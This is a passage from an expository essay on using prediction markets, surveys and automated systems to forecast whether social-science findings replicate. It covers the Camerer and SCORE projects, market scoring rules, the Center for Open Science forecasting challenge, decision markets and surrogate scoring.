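One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. Wegener could have offered bets at odds that implied a 20% chance of being right. Critics who called the theory impossible would have had to take the bets or let the odds stand. Hanson also imagined laboratories funding research through such markets. A laboratory might spend $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, bet on the answer before publishing it, and make $400,000 when the price moved.

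Replication markets cover only claims that someone is about to test, so they can usually settle within months, whereas a market on Wegener's theory of continental drift might have needed a century.

### One market from start to finish

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, ran markets on 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. They proceeded as follows:

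1. They chose one claim from each paper, the result that its authors had emphasised most. If several results tied, they preferred one about economic efficiency, then one from the last experiment, and otherwise chose at random.
2. They defined success as an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.) Each replication was large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported.
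3. They gave each trader 100 tokens. The 97 people who traded were mostly doctoral students, postdocs and professors. Authors of the original papers could not take part.
4. Trading ran from 22 April to 3 May 2015. A contract paid one token if the claim replicated and nothing if it didn't, and every contract opened at 0.50. Traders who expected failure could sell contracts they didn't own. At a price of 0.60 they put up 0.40 tokens, which they lost if the claim replicated and got back with a profit of 0.60 if it failed.
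5. Four teams ran the replications without seeing the prices, so that the prices couldn't influence their work.
6. In early 2016 the organisers paid 50 cents for each token that traders had earned.

Tokens that a trader never invested were worth nothing. This encouraged people to trade, but it also gave anyone with tokens left on the last day a reason to buy almost anything, even at a price they thought was slightly too high.

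### How an automated dealer sets the price

Replication markets attract few traders. In the psychology markets that Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) describe in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, a typical claim had 27 traders and 57 trades in two weeks. If traders could only trade with each other, a buyer would often have to wait for a seller, so the organisers used a computer program that always offers to buy and sell.

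The dealer follows the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) sets out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The price serves as a forecast that anyone may replace. A trader who moves it from r to q receives

b × ln(q / r) if the claim replicates
b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − r)) if it doesn't

where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. This is the logarithmic score of the new forecast minus that of the old one. A trader can't change the old forecast, so on any single trade they maximize their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe.

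With b = 100, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 33.6 if the claim replicates and loses 51.1 if it doesn't. A trader who believes 0.7 expects to gain

0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1 = 8.2

In practice, this trader buys 84.7 contracts for 51.1 tokens. The dealer raises the price slightly with each contract it sells, using the formula

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

where s is the number of contracts sold so far, minus those bought back or sold short by traders.

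Suppose a second trader then lowers the price to 0.6. This trader loses 15.4 if the claim replicates and gains 28.8 if it fails. If it replicates, the sponsor pays the two traders 33.6 − 15.4 = 18.2 in total, the same as it would have paid one trader for moving the price straight from 0.5 to 0.6. The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. For a market that opens at 0.5, the maximum cost is b × ln 2 = 69, reached when traders push the price all the way to the correct answer.

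In the economics markets, a loss of 69 tokens on every claim would have cost about 620 dollars in total. The organisers gave traders tokens worth 4,850 dollars, so most of the money went on the traders' starting stakes.

A larger b makes prices harder to move. In the economics markets, a trader who spent an entire endowment on one claim could move its price from 0.50 to 0.82. A trader who believed that each of the 18 claims had a 0.7 chance of replicating could afford to move fewer than two of the opening prices to 0.7.

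These stakes are also too small to pay for careful reading. In the running example, the reviewer would forecast 0.58 before reading the paper. If the price is already 0.58 and b is 100 dollars, reading the paper adds only about 8 dollars to the reviewer's expected profit. b would have to be about 2,500 dollars for that gain to cover 200 dollars' worth of work. A trader who arrives later with the same information would earn nothing. The traders in these projects probably relied heavily on what they already knew, or read the papers out of interest.

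### The record before SCORE

Four projects ran replication markets before DARPA's SCORE program ran its own. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled their results. They covered 103 claims:

- 40 from psychology journals, using the forecasts of Dreber and colleagues;
- the 18 from economics;
- 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, which *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) reports;
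- 24 from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated classic and recent psychology experiments in many laboratories, with forecasts that Forsell and colleagues published in 2019.

Before trading, participants also stated in a survey how likely each claim was to replicate. The table counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5, and gives rank correlations between forecasts and outcomes:

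| Project | Replicated | Average final price | Prices correct | Survey averages correct | Correlation, prices | Correlation, surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Economics | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Many Labs 2 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
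| All 103 claims | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Traders overestimated the chance of replication by about 14 percentage points on average. Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Of the 31 claims with a final price below 0.5, 28 failed to replicate, but so did 25 of the other 72.

The economics result is only weak evidence that the market forecast poorly. Every final price was above 0.5, so the market predicted that every claim would replicate, and its 61% accuracy is the share that did. The prices also covered a narrow range, from 0.59 to 0.94. Camerer and colleagues simulated outcomes as if each price were exactly the right probability, and found an average correlation between prices and outcomes of only about 0.25 with 18 claims. The observed correlation of 0.30 is therefore compatible with both very good and poor forecasts.

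Correlations were highest in the two projects whose replications had the most statistical power. Original studies often exaggerate the size of an effect, so a replication designed to detect the original size can miss a smaller real one. The *Nature* and *Science* project guarded against this by collecting more data after a first failure, until it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Fewer failures to detect real effects would make outcomes easier to predict. But the projects also differed in their fields and traders, and four projects are too few to separate these explanations.

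Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the total reduction in price error came in the first hour and 90% within a week. Later trades mostly added noise. The scoring rule encourages people to trade early because the first person to correct a price takes the profit.

A market price forecasts whether a replication will succeed, and it can be converted into a probability that the claim is true. If replications succeed for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a price of 0.55, the average in the psychology markets, implies a probability of 0.59. Dreber and colleagues calculated this probability for each claim and also inferred how probable the claim had been before the original study. Their median estimates were 9% before the original study and 56% after it. After the replications, the median rose to 98% for claims that replicated and fell to 6% for those that didn't. The 9% is the least secure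 of these figures because it depends on the original study's stated false-positive rate being accurate. If researchers tried several analyses and published the best one, false positives were more common than stated, and the claims must have been more plausible at the start to justify the same prices.

### Twenty-eight classic findings

Another set of markets gave weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, report forecasts for well-known findings in social psychology and decision making. The median original paper had 1,039 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications with online participants, using samples large enough for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect. Traders received 50 dollars each and bet on 12 claims in December 2019 and 16 in September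 2020, more than five years before the article was published.

Sixteen of the 28 claims (57%) replicated, whereas the average market price was 0.70 and the average survey forecast was 0.65. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for prices (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for surveys (−0.12 to 0.58). If values above 0.5 count as predictions of replication, prices and survey averages were each right about 18 claims, only two more than predicting that every claim would replicate.

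The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, but with so few claims, this difference could easily be chance. Success was harder to judge for eight of the claims, because it depended on how many of several tests were significant. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. The interval for the correlation between prices and outcomes includes the 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues found in the pooled data using the same type of correlation, so the new results are consistent with the earlier ones. However, they don't support the high accuracy of the *Nature* and *Science* markets.

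### Whether markets beat surveys

In the pooled data, prices were on the right side of 0.5 for 75 claims and survey averages for 68, a difference that could be due to chance. Prices had a clearly lower absolute error, 0.384 compared with 0.423 for survey averages. But absolute error favours extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues treated each survey answer as a vote for success or failure and used the share of votes for success as the forecast, the surveys' error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the markets'.

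The Brier score gives a fairer comparison. The averages, spreads and correlations in the pooled data imply a score of about 0.19 for prices and 0.21 for surveys. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. For the 28 classic findings, the scores were 0.22 and 0.24, and the difference was not statistically significant. Markets may therefore have a small advantage. With hindsight, lowering every price in the pooled data by 14 points would have improved the markets' score by 0.02, more than their advantage over the surveys.

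The survey also differed somewhat from an ordinary one. The main analyses included only people who went on to trade, and they may have answered more carefully because they knew they would soon bet on the same claims. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest randomising the order of the survey and the market. They also doubt that the extra accuracy is worth the cost of running a market.

### What the original p-value already predicts

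Traders could see the original study's statistics, which are informative by themselves. In the pooled data, 74% of claims with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28% of the rest (16 of 57). Predicting that every claim in the first group would replicate and every claim in the second would fail gives 75 correct predictions out of 103, the same number as the markets. Market prices correlated more strongly with outcomes than this split did (0.58 compared with 0.46), so traders probably added some information beyond it.

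In the economics project, claims with lower original p-values and larger original samples replicated more often. Each feature's correlation with replication was roughly 0.5 or more in absolute value, compared with 0.30 for market prices. Only one of the eight claims with an original p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reports about 70% accuracy for a statistical model that combines several such features, similar to the markets.

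Trading doesn't always improve on the p-value. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes markets whose opening prices were based on the original p-values. The opening prices were on the right side of 0.5 for 76% of claims, and the final prices for 69%. The correlation with outcomes was 0.47 for opening prices and 0.41 for final prices. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

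New hypotheses have no original p-value for forecasters to use. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants forecast tests of 22 new hypotheses from another DARPA program, and the researchers found little evidence that the participants could predict the results. The small sample and unfamiliar Bayesian tests may have contributed. In surveys, experts have successfully predicted the results of some new experiments. Still, a journal shouldn't assume that traders who can spot weak published results can also judge untested ideas.

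## DARPA's SCORE program and machine predictions of replication

In 2019 DARPA began a far larger test of whether people or machines can predict replications, the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) program. Eventually, 865 researchers took part. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US Department of Defense uses social science to design plans and guide investments, so unreliable findings could mislead it. Adam Russell, then a program manager at DARPA, imagined a kind of credit score for research, according to The New York Times (2026).

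The Center for Open Science describes how the teams divided the work:

- The Center itself drew claims from 3,900 papers, which 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, and coordinated the replications and reproductions.
- Two teams collected human forecasts. Charles Twardy led Replication Markets, and Fiona Fidler led repliCATS at the University of Melbourne.
- Three teams built automated systems: Synthetic Markets at Pennsylvania State University, MACROSCORE at the University of Southern California, and A+ at the company TwoSix Technologies.
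- The Metascience Lab at Eötvös Loránd University ran the robustness checks.

### What the replications found

Replication teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual standard, a statistically significant effect with the original pattern, 151 claims (55%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts only once, the figure is 49%. About 10% of papers produced a significant result with an opposing pattern, and 40% showed no significant effect. (Other definitions of success give rates from 29% to 75%.)

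*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* also reports smaller effects in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1%. Some shrinkage was predictable, because the researchers chose only positive results to replicate, and studies that happen to overestimate an effect are more likely to report a positive result.

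The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But with the median sample of 545 people, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about 65% of the time.

### Betting on 3,000 claims

Replication Markets collected forecasts in monthly rounds of about 300 claims. Gordon (2021), in *Estimating credibility of science claims*, sets out the design:

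1. For a week, participants answered surveys in batches of ten claims. The four people with the best scores in each batch won 80, 40, 20 and 20 dollars. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the organisers used surrogate scoring, which replaces the outcome with an estimate from other people's answers.
2. Markets on all the claims then opened for two weeks. Each trader received 300 points, plus up to 30% more for regular participation. The opening price was 0.80 if the original p-value was 0.001 or less, 0.40 if it was above that but no more than 0.01, and 0.30 if it was higher.
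3. Traders bought contracts on success or failure. A correct contract paid one point if a team tested the claim. If nobody tested it, both kinds of contract paid nothing.
4. The organisers planned to share out about 9,000 dollars for each round once the replications were finished, in proportion to the points that traders had earned.

*You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a recruitment notice, offered more than 100,000 dollars in prizes for forecasts on 3,000 claims. Each claim carried about 30 dollars in market prizes and 16 dollars in survey prizes, shared among everyone who forecast it. Careful reading costs one reviewer 200 dollars in the running example, far more than the combined prizes for a claim, so the design rewarded quick judgements.

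Traders also had few points to bet. Moving a price from 0.40 to 0.70 meant risking 100 points, so someone without a bonus had enough for three such moves in a round of 300 claims. Liu and colleagues report that about 150 participants were active at one stage in 2020. By comparison, the economics markets had 97 traders for 18 claims.

The pandemic delayed the replications needed to settle the markets. In 2021, Gordon expected them to be finished in 2022, about two years after most of the trading. No results came out between rounds, so traders couldn't use them to improve their forecasts in the next round.

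Before the first round, the team asked 226 people to forecast replication rates across the whole program. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports an average forecast of 49%. That was exactly the share of papers that later replicated. The forecasts for particular fields and years were less accurate. Respondents expected 58% in economics and 42% in psychology, but both fields ended up between 42.5% and 49%. They also expected the rate to rise from 43% for the oldest papers to 55% for the newest, but the replications showed no significant trend. With only 24 economics papers tested, the replications could have missed a real difference between fields.

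### Discussing the claims in groups

The repliCATS team used structured discussion instead of bets. The University of Melbourne's *repliCATS* page calls the method IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants study a claim, judge it, discuss it in a group, and then judge it again. A formula combines the individual answers into one score. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the data, lists 38 such formulas and 4,000 assessed claims, including the 3,000 that the team shared with Replication Markets.

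Participants also wrote down their reasons, so readers can see why a group doubted a claim, which they can't learn from a market price. Paying these groups by peer prediction would be difficult, because that method assumes that people don't talk to one another before reporting.

Expertise may matter less than expected. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), the study of COVID-19 preprints, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants when both followed a structured process. But their judgements of the same 100 claims had a correlation of only 0.48, so the groups often disagreed about which claims to trust.

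### What 37 replications can show

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, a preprint by Mody and 33 co-authors, compares both sets of forecasts with 37 high-power replications:

| Method | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

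Each team combined its participants' answers in several ways, which is presumably why the preprint reports medians and ranges. The 76% and 78% in the Center for Open Science's announcement are the results of the best-performing methods.

The AUC, or ROC-AUC, is the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that failed, so guessing gives 0.5. If 18 of the 37 claims replicated, there are 18 × 19 = 342 ways to pair a success with a failure, and an AUC of 0.76 means that the forecasts ranked about 260 of those pairs correctly. The AUC measures only ranking, so adding 0.1 to every forecast would leave it unchanged, even if the forecasts were already too optimistic.

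If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The forecasts are therefore better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, but their true AUC could be mediocre or excellent.

There are too few replications to show which method is better. An accuracy of 73% means 27 correct predictions, and 68% means 25. Even if the two methods disagreed on only a fifth of claims, confirming a true difference of five percentage points would take about 600 replications.

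It is also unclear how much the traders improved on the opening prices. On his blog, ctwardy, Twardy put the accuracy of the simple p-value rule behind those prices at 60–70%. At 70%, the rule would get 26 of the 37 claims right, one fewer than the market.

The 37 claims may not represent the other 3,000 either, because which papers got tested depended largely on time and cost. Psychology papers made up 24% of the sample but 35% of the papers with completed replications. Forecasts could be more or less accurate for studies that are too slow or expensive to repeat. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, which would be stronger evidence, but the preprint gives the number as 37.

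### Three automated systems

The machines did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the three SCORE systems and found that all three failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Between them, the systems used markets of trading programs, statistical models of a paper's features, networks of linked facts, and analysis of the arguments in the text.

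The developers designed the systems to predict how human experts would rate each claim, and the systems matched the overall spread of human ratings modestly well. A system can match that spread without distinguishing good claims from bad ones. For example, randomly shuffling the human forecasts among the claims would leave the spread unchanged but lower the AUC to about 0.5.

This weakens the earlier case for automated prediction. Altmejd and colleagues' statistical model was right about 70% of the time, but its data came from replication projects in experimental psychology and economics. SCORE's claims also came from fields such as criminology, education and public administration, and many rested on existing data instead of experiments. A model trained to recognize weak psychology experiments may have little useful information for judging such claims.

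### People and programs in one market

The Pennsylvania State group also let people trade alongside its programs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The group ran them in April 2023, before the outcomes were public.

The trading programs, which were not language models, each represented one past study from a training set of 402 with known replication results. A program bought only contracts predicting that a new paper would have the same replication result as its own study. It traded when the two were similar enough on 41 features, including the statistics, the authors' records and the journal. The training process kept the programs that made money and added slightly altered copies of them.

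Ninety-seven researchers received the papers two days in advance and traded online for 12 hours. Each earned 40 dollars for participating and had 25 dollars to invest in each of five markets. One of the five, chosen at random afterwards, paid out in real money if the person had made at least three trades.

On their own, the programs predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, with prices between 0.61 and 0.76. Seventeen did. The final prices give these results:

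| Market | Claims | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 |
| People and programs | 30 | 16 | 0.246 |
| People only | 15 | 9 | 0.244 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets matched or outperformed the programs in most fields. The hybrid market had a lower average error than the programs in economics, sociology, psychology and political science, and a higher one in marketing and education. But each comparison used only five claims, and the difference in psychology was tiny (0.523 compared with 0.528). Over all 30 claims, neither market did noticeably better than always predicting 0.5.

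The people-only markets covered three fields, and their result depends heavily on one sociology claim. The paper gives that claim's final price as 0.23 but classifies the price as a prediction of success. If the correct price was 0.77, people alone were right about ten of the 15 claims, with a Brier score of 0.21. In that case, adding the programs probably made the forecasts worse.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

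In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone to predict replication outcomes using language models, AI agents or any other automated technique. According to its rules page, teams receive about 300 past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, they receive details of the article, the result chosen for replication and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim from the first round was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time.

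| Round | Teams | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autumn 2025 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2, winter 2025–26 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | about 45 points |
| 3, spring 2026 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

The last column compares replication rates for the fifth of claims that teams rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest. In the second round, about 78% of the top fifth and 33% of the bottom fifth replicated.

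Seven new teams joined for the second round, and every team could train on the 132 outcomes from the first, which came from SCORE like the new claims. According to the Center for Open Science preprint on the first two rounds, the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, and the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison.

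The third round used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. Teams submitted forecasts for 46 claims, 41 of which had finished replications. The Center for Open Science suggests in its report on the round that teams had learned to expect a replication rate about ten percentage points too high. An error of that size adds only about 0.01 to the Brier score, so it can't explain the worst results. High forecasts were also much too confident, and with 41 claims some of the decline may be due to chance.

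Chance could also have helped the eight successful teams, because the Center counts only the best of up to three sets of forecasts from each team. A team that knows nothing and gives each claim either 0.4 or 0.6 at random has about a 27% chance of scoring below 0.25 on 41 claims with one set, and about a 60% chance with the best of three independent sets. Eight successes out of 15 is therefore weak evidence by itself. The second round is much more convincing, because with 130 claims the best of three random sets scores below 0.25 only about a third of the time, and 15 teams out of 15 would almost never succeed by luck.

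The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 for automated prediction to be a practical way of evaluating research. The human replication markets before SCORE scored about 0.19, though on different claims. After the second round, Brian Nosek, the Center's executive director, told The New York Times that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but needed to become much more accurate. The Center promised a fuller analysis of the contest for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to be out as of early December.

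### Why replications may be harder to predict than the news

AI does much better in general forecasting contests on politics, economics and other current events. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters, and AI systems took the top two places in that season's Metaculus Cup. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* described the best AI forecasters as competitive with strong human ones.

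These results are less contradictory than they look, because the general contests compare AI with people, while the replication contest compares it with a constant forecast of 0.5. If replications are hard for everyone to predict, an AI system could match good human forecasters and still score only slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.25. The SCORE results are also weak evidence about current AI, because they come from systems built years ago.

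Still, noise in the tests is one good reason to expect replications to be hard to predict. Suppose a forecaster knows that the true correlation is 0.10. With the median SCORE sample, the best possible forecast is a 0.65 chance of replication, and its expected Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23. Even a perfectly informed forecaster would therefore average above the Center's target of 0.20 on a set of such claims. Claims with large effects or no effect are more predictable, so the best achievable score depends on the contest's mix of claims.

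Another is that journals have already filtered the claims. Nearly all of them report a significant result, and about half replicate, so a contest contains few easy cases. Someone forecasting current events can often start from a lopsided base rate, such as how rarely a government falls in a given month, and then follow the news, but a paper from 2014 usually produces no news before its replication. The most useful evidence may be the analyses that researchers ran but left out of the paper, which neither a person nor a machine can read.

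Training data are also scarce, because only hundreds of suitable replication outcomes exist and each new one takes months of work. The published literature is plentiful but a misleading substitute, because it over-represents studies with positive results. A language model trained on it may therefore assign too high a probability to such results.

Some social science results do seem predictable. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* cites work from 2026 suggesting that language models forecast the effects of survey experiments no worse than people do. The tournament should help to separate the explanations, because entrants will read the plans of randomised trials that are still running and forecast their results before journals can select the successes. The organisers expect to release the questions in December 2026, score forecasts as trials finish during 2027, and announce the winners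 of a $500,000 prize pool in January 2028.

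## Paying forecasters for claims that are never tested

Traders in Replication Markets forecast 3,000 claims, and the main comparison of their forecasts with outcomes covers 37 of them. A sponsor can still pay for forecasts of claims that nobody tests. But as payments depend less on real tests, the scheme relies more on forecasters not coordinating with one another.

### Testing a few claims at random

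If a journal tests each claim with probability t, it can pay

score ÷ t if it tests the claim
nothing if it doesn't

If the journal tests each claim with probability t and pays score ÷ t for those it tests, the average payment is t × (score ÷ t), which equals the score. A forecaster therefore expects the same pay as if the journal tested every claim, and the honest forecast is still the best one. If the journal tested 37 claims out of 3,000, it would multiply each score by about 81.

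Even without the multiplier, a small chance of being paid by a proper score gives reviewers a reason to be honest. The multiplier pays them for effort. In the running example, reading a paper raises the reviewer's expected payment by 200 dollars if a replication is certain to follow. If only one claim in 81 gets a replication and the journal doesn't multiply the payment, reading is worth about 2.50 dollars.

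The drawback is risk, because a reviewer who forecasts 0.74 would have a 98.8% chance of earning nothing. Otherwise they would earn about $394,000 if the claim replicated and about $191,000 if it didn't. Forecasting more claims lowers this risk, but a reviewer who forecasts ten still has an 88% chance that the journal tests none of them. With 300 claims, that chance falls to about 2%. The journal can also reward forecasts with chances to win a fixed prize, which keeps cautious forecasters honest but leaves most of them with nothing.

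The claims to be tested also have to be chosen at random, which they weren't in SCORE. If forecasters can guess that teams will mostly repeat cheap online experiments, they have little reason to read anything else. The problem is worse if the choice is related to the outcome. For example, if authors share their materials only when they trust their own result, the best forecast is the replication rate among claims whose authors cooperate, which is probably too high for the rest.

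### Letting prices choose the tests

Selecting claims at random means testing some that may not need it. A decision market instead uses the forecasts to choose which claims to test, for example those that traders doubt most. Traders can then influence whether they get paid, which can make honest forecasting unprofitable.

Suppose the journal tests only claims with a final price below 0.5 and cancels all bets on the others. One claim is priced at 0.45, and a trader has good reason to believe its chance of replicating is 0.70. If the trader moves the price to 0.70, the journal won't test the claim and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead moves it to just under 0.5, the journal tests the claim and the trader earns about 4.5 tokens on average, given the automated dealer described earlier with b = 100. The journal then gets a misleading price and wastes a test on a claim that will probably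 replicate.

Now suppose the journal also tests a random tenth of the claims priced at 0.5 or above, and multiplies traders' profits and losses on those by ten. Moving the price to 0.70 earns 12.7 tokens on average, so the trader does best by being honest. Chen, Kash and two colleagues proved the general result in 2011. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their result, which is that a decision market makes honesty strictly best only if every possible decision has some chance of being taken. If a claim has no chance of selection, no payment can depend on its outcome, so nothing rewards an honest forecast of it. The same paper describes an exception in which people report simultaneously and their uncertainty about one another's reports can replace the random draw. The exception doesn't apply to traders who watch a price move, because they have no such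 uncertainty.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried this with 41 experiments that the journal *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018. All the original studies had recruited participants through Mechanical Turk. In November 2021, 162 researchers traded for two weeks, each with 100 tokens worth 50 dollars. They knew the rule in advance:

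- The organisers would replicate the 12 claims with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest, and a correct contract on any of these would pay one token.
- They would also replicate two of the other 17 claims, chosen at random, and a correct contract on these would pay 17/2 = 8.5 tokens.
- Contracts on the remaining 15 claims would pay nothing.

A correct contract on one of the 17 middle claims was therefore worth 2/17 × 8.5 = 1 token on average, the same as a correct contract on any other claim. But traders had a 15 in 17 chance of losing whatever they spent on it, so cautious traders had a reason to avoid claims with middling prices.

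Ten of the 12 highest-priced claims replicated (83%), and so did four of the 12 lowest-priced claims (33%). These rates were close to the groups' average prices of 0.87 and 0.30. Neither of the two randomly chosen claims replicated. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.71. Holzmeister and colleagues had expected about 0.67 because they were testing the claims with the most extreme prices, which should be the easiest to predict.

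A survey of the same traders did nearly as well as the market. Its Brier score was 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market, and the difference could be due to chance. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may be good enough for choosing what to replicate.

The experiment also tested 26 of its 41 claims, a far larger share than a journal could afford to test. If a journal used prices to choose 35 claims out of 3,000 and chose two more at random, the multiplier for those two would be nearly 1,500. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small selection probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the sponsor to large losses in the worst case.

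### Correcting a noisy stand-in for the outcome

A journal that can't test a claim may have other evidence of whether it is true, such as another reviewer's verdict. Scoring forecasts against that verdict would reward people for predicting the reviewer's mistakes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows how to remove this bias if the journal knows how often the verdict is wrong.

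Let y be the truth and z the stand-in, each either 1 or 0. There are two error rates:

- e₁ is the probability that z is 0 when y is 1.
- e₀ is the probability that z is 1 when y is 0.

Let S₁ and S₀ be the proper scores that a forecast would earn if y were 1 or 0. The journal needs two payments, R₁ when z is 1 and R₀ when z is 0, that give the right score on average whatever the truth is:

(1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀ = S₁
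e₀R₁ + (1 − e₀)R₀ = S₀

Solving these gives

R₁ = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
R₀ = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

In the running example, a colleague likes 80% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, so e₁ is 0.2 and e₀ is 0.3. If the score is one minus the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a paper a 0.8 probability of being sound should get 0.96 if it is sound and 0.36 if it isn't. Under the formulas, the forecaster is paid 1.2 if the colleague likes the paper and 0 if not. The average payment is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 for a sound paper and 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 for an unsound one.

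On average, the journal pays what it would if it could see the ground truth, so it can cover 200 dollars' worth of reading with M = 3,333 dollars, compared with 8,000 dollars under the original peer prediction method. Pay is again more variable, because the gap between the two payments is the gap between the two true scores divided by 1 − e₀ − e₁. Here that doubles the gap, and if both error rates were 0.45, it would multiply it by ten. If the error rates added up to 1, the verdict would carry no information about the truth and the method would fail.

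### Estimating the error rates from agreement

The journal doesn't know e₀ and e₁, but it can estimate them if at least three reviewers judge each of many similar papers. When reviewers report probabilities, the method first turns each one into a yes or no by a random draw, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" 70% of the time. Let p be the share of papers that are sound. Then

share of "yes" verdicts = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀
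share of papers on which two reviewers both say "yes" = p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²
share on which three all say "yes" = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³

If reviewers in the running example report their impressions honestly, these shares are 0.60, 0.42 and 0.318. They fit only one pattern, in which 60% of papers are of a kind that reviewers like 80% of the time and 40% are of a kind they like 30% of the time. The journal can't tell from the equations alone which kind is sound. It also has to know whether more than half of its papers are sound, and it can't use the method if exactly half are.

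With enough papers and reviewers, honest reporting is a reviewer's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports carry some information about the truth. The proof assumes that each reviewer uses the same strategy for every paper and that reviewers' impressions are independent given the truth.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of existing forecasts. Seven were mainly about world events, and seven came from MIT studies with questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. They calculated each person's surrogate score from other people's answers and compared it with the true score. With the Brier score, the correlation was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets. The next-best method exceeded 0.8 in at most six sets, and Determinant Mutual Information in at most two, though its designer never intended it to measure accuracy. Surrogate scores were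 close to the true ones for good forecasters and understated the errors of poor ones.

These results should carry over only partly to replication. In the sets about world events, the majority answer was right for at least 86% of questions. Replication markets have been right about 73% of the time, which is closer to the MIT sets, where the majority was right for 58% to 76% of questions. Nobody in the 14 sets earned money from a surrogate score, so the test gives little evidence of how people would respond to one.

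Reviewers who agree to give every paper the same forecast earn nothing, because their verdicts then match only as often as they would by chance and the estimated error rates add up to 1. They earn much more if they agree to base their forecasts on a paper's length. Suppose 60% of papers are long and everyone reports 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The verdicts always match, so the equations imply that reviewers never make mistakes, and each earns the maximum score of 1, while honest reviewers average 0.82. Liu and colleagues rule out this kind of coordination by assumption.

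The same problem may arise more often from honest mistakes. If a flawed measure misleads every reviewer in the same way, the method will treat their shared mistake as the truth.

### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

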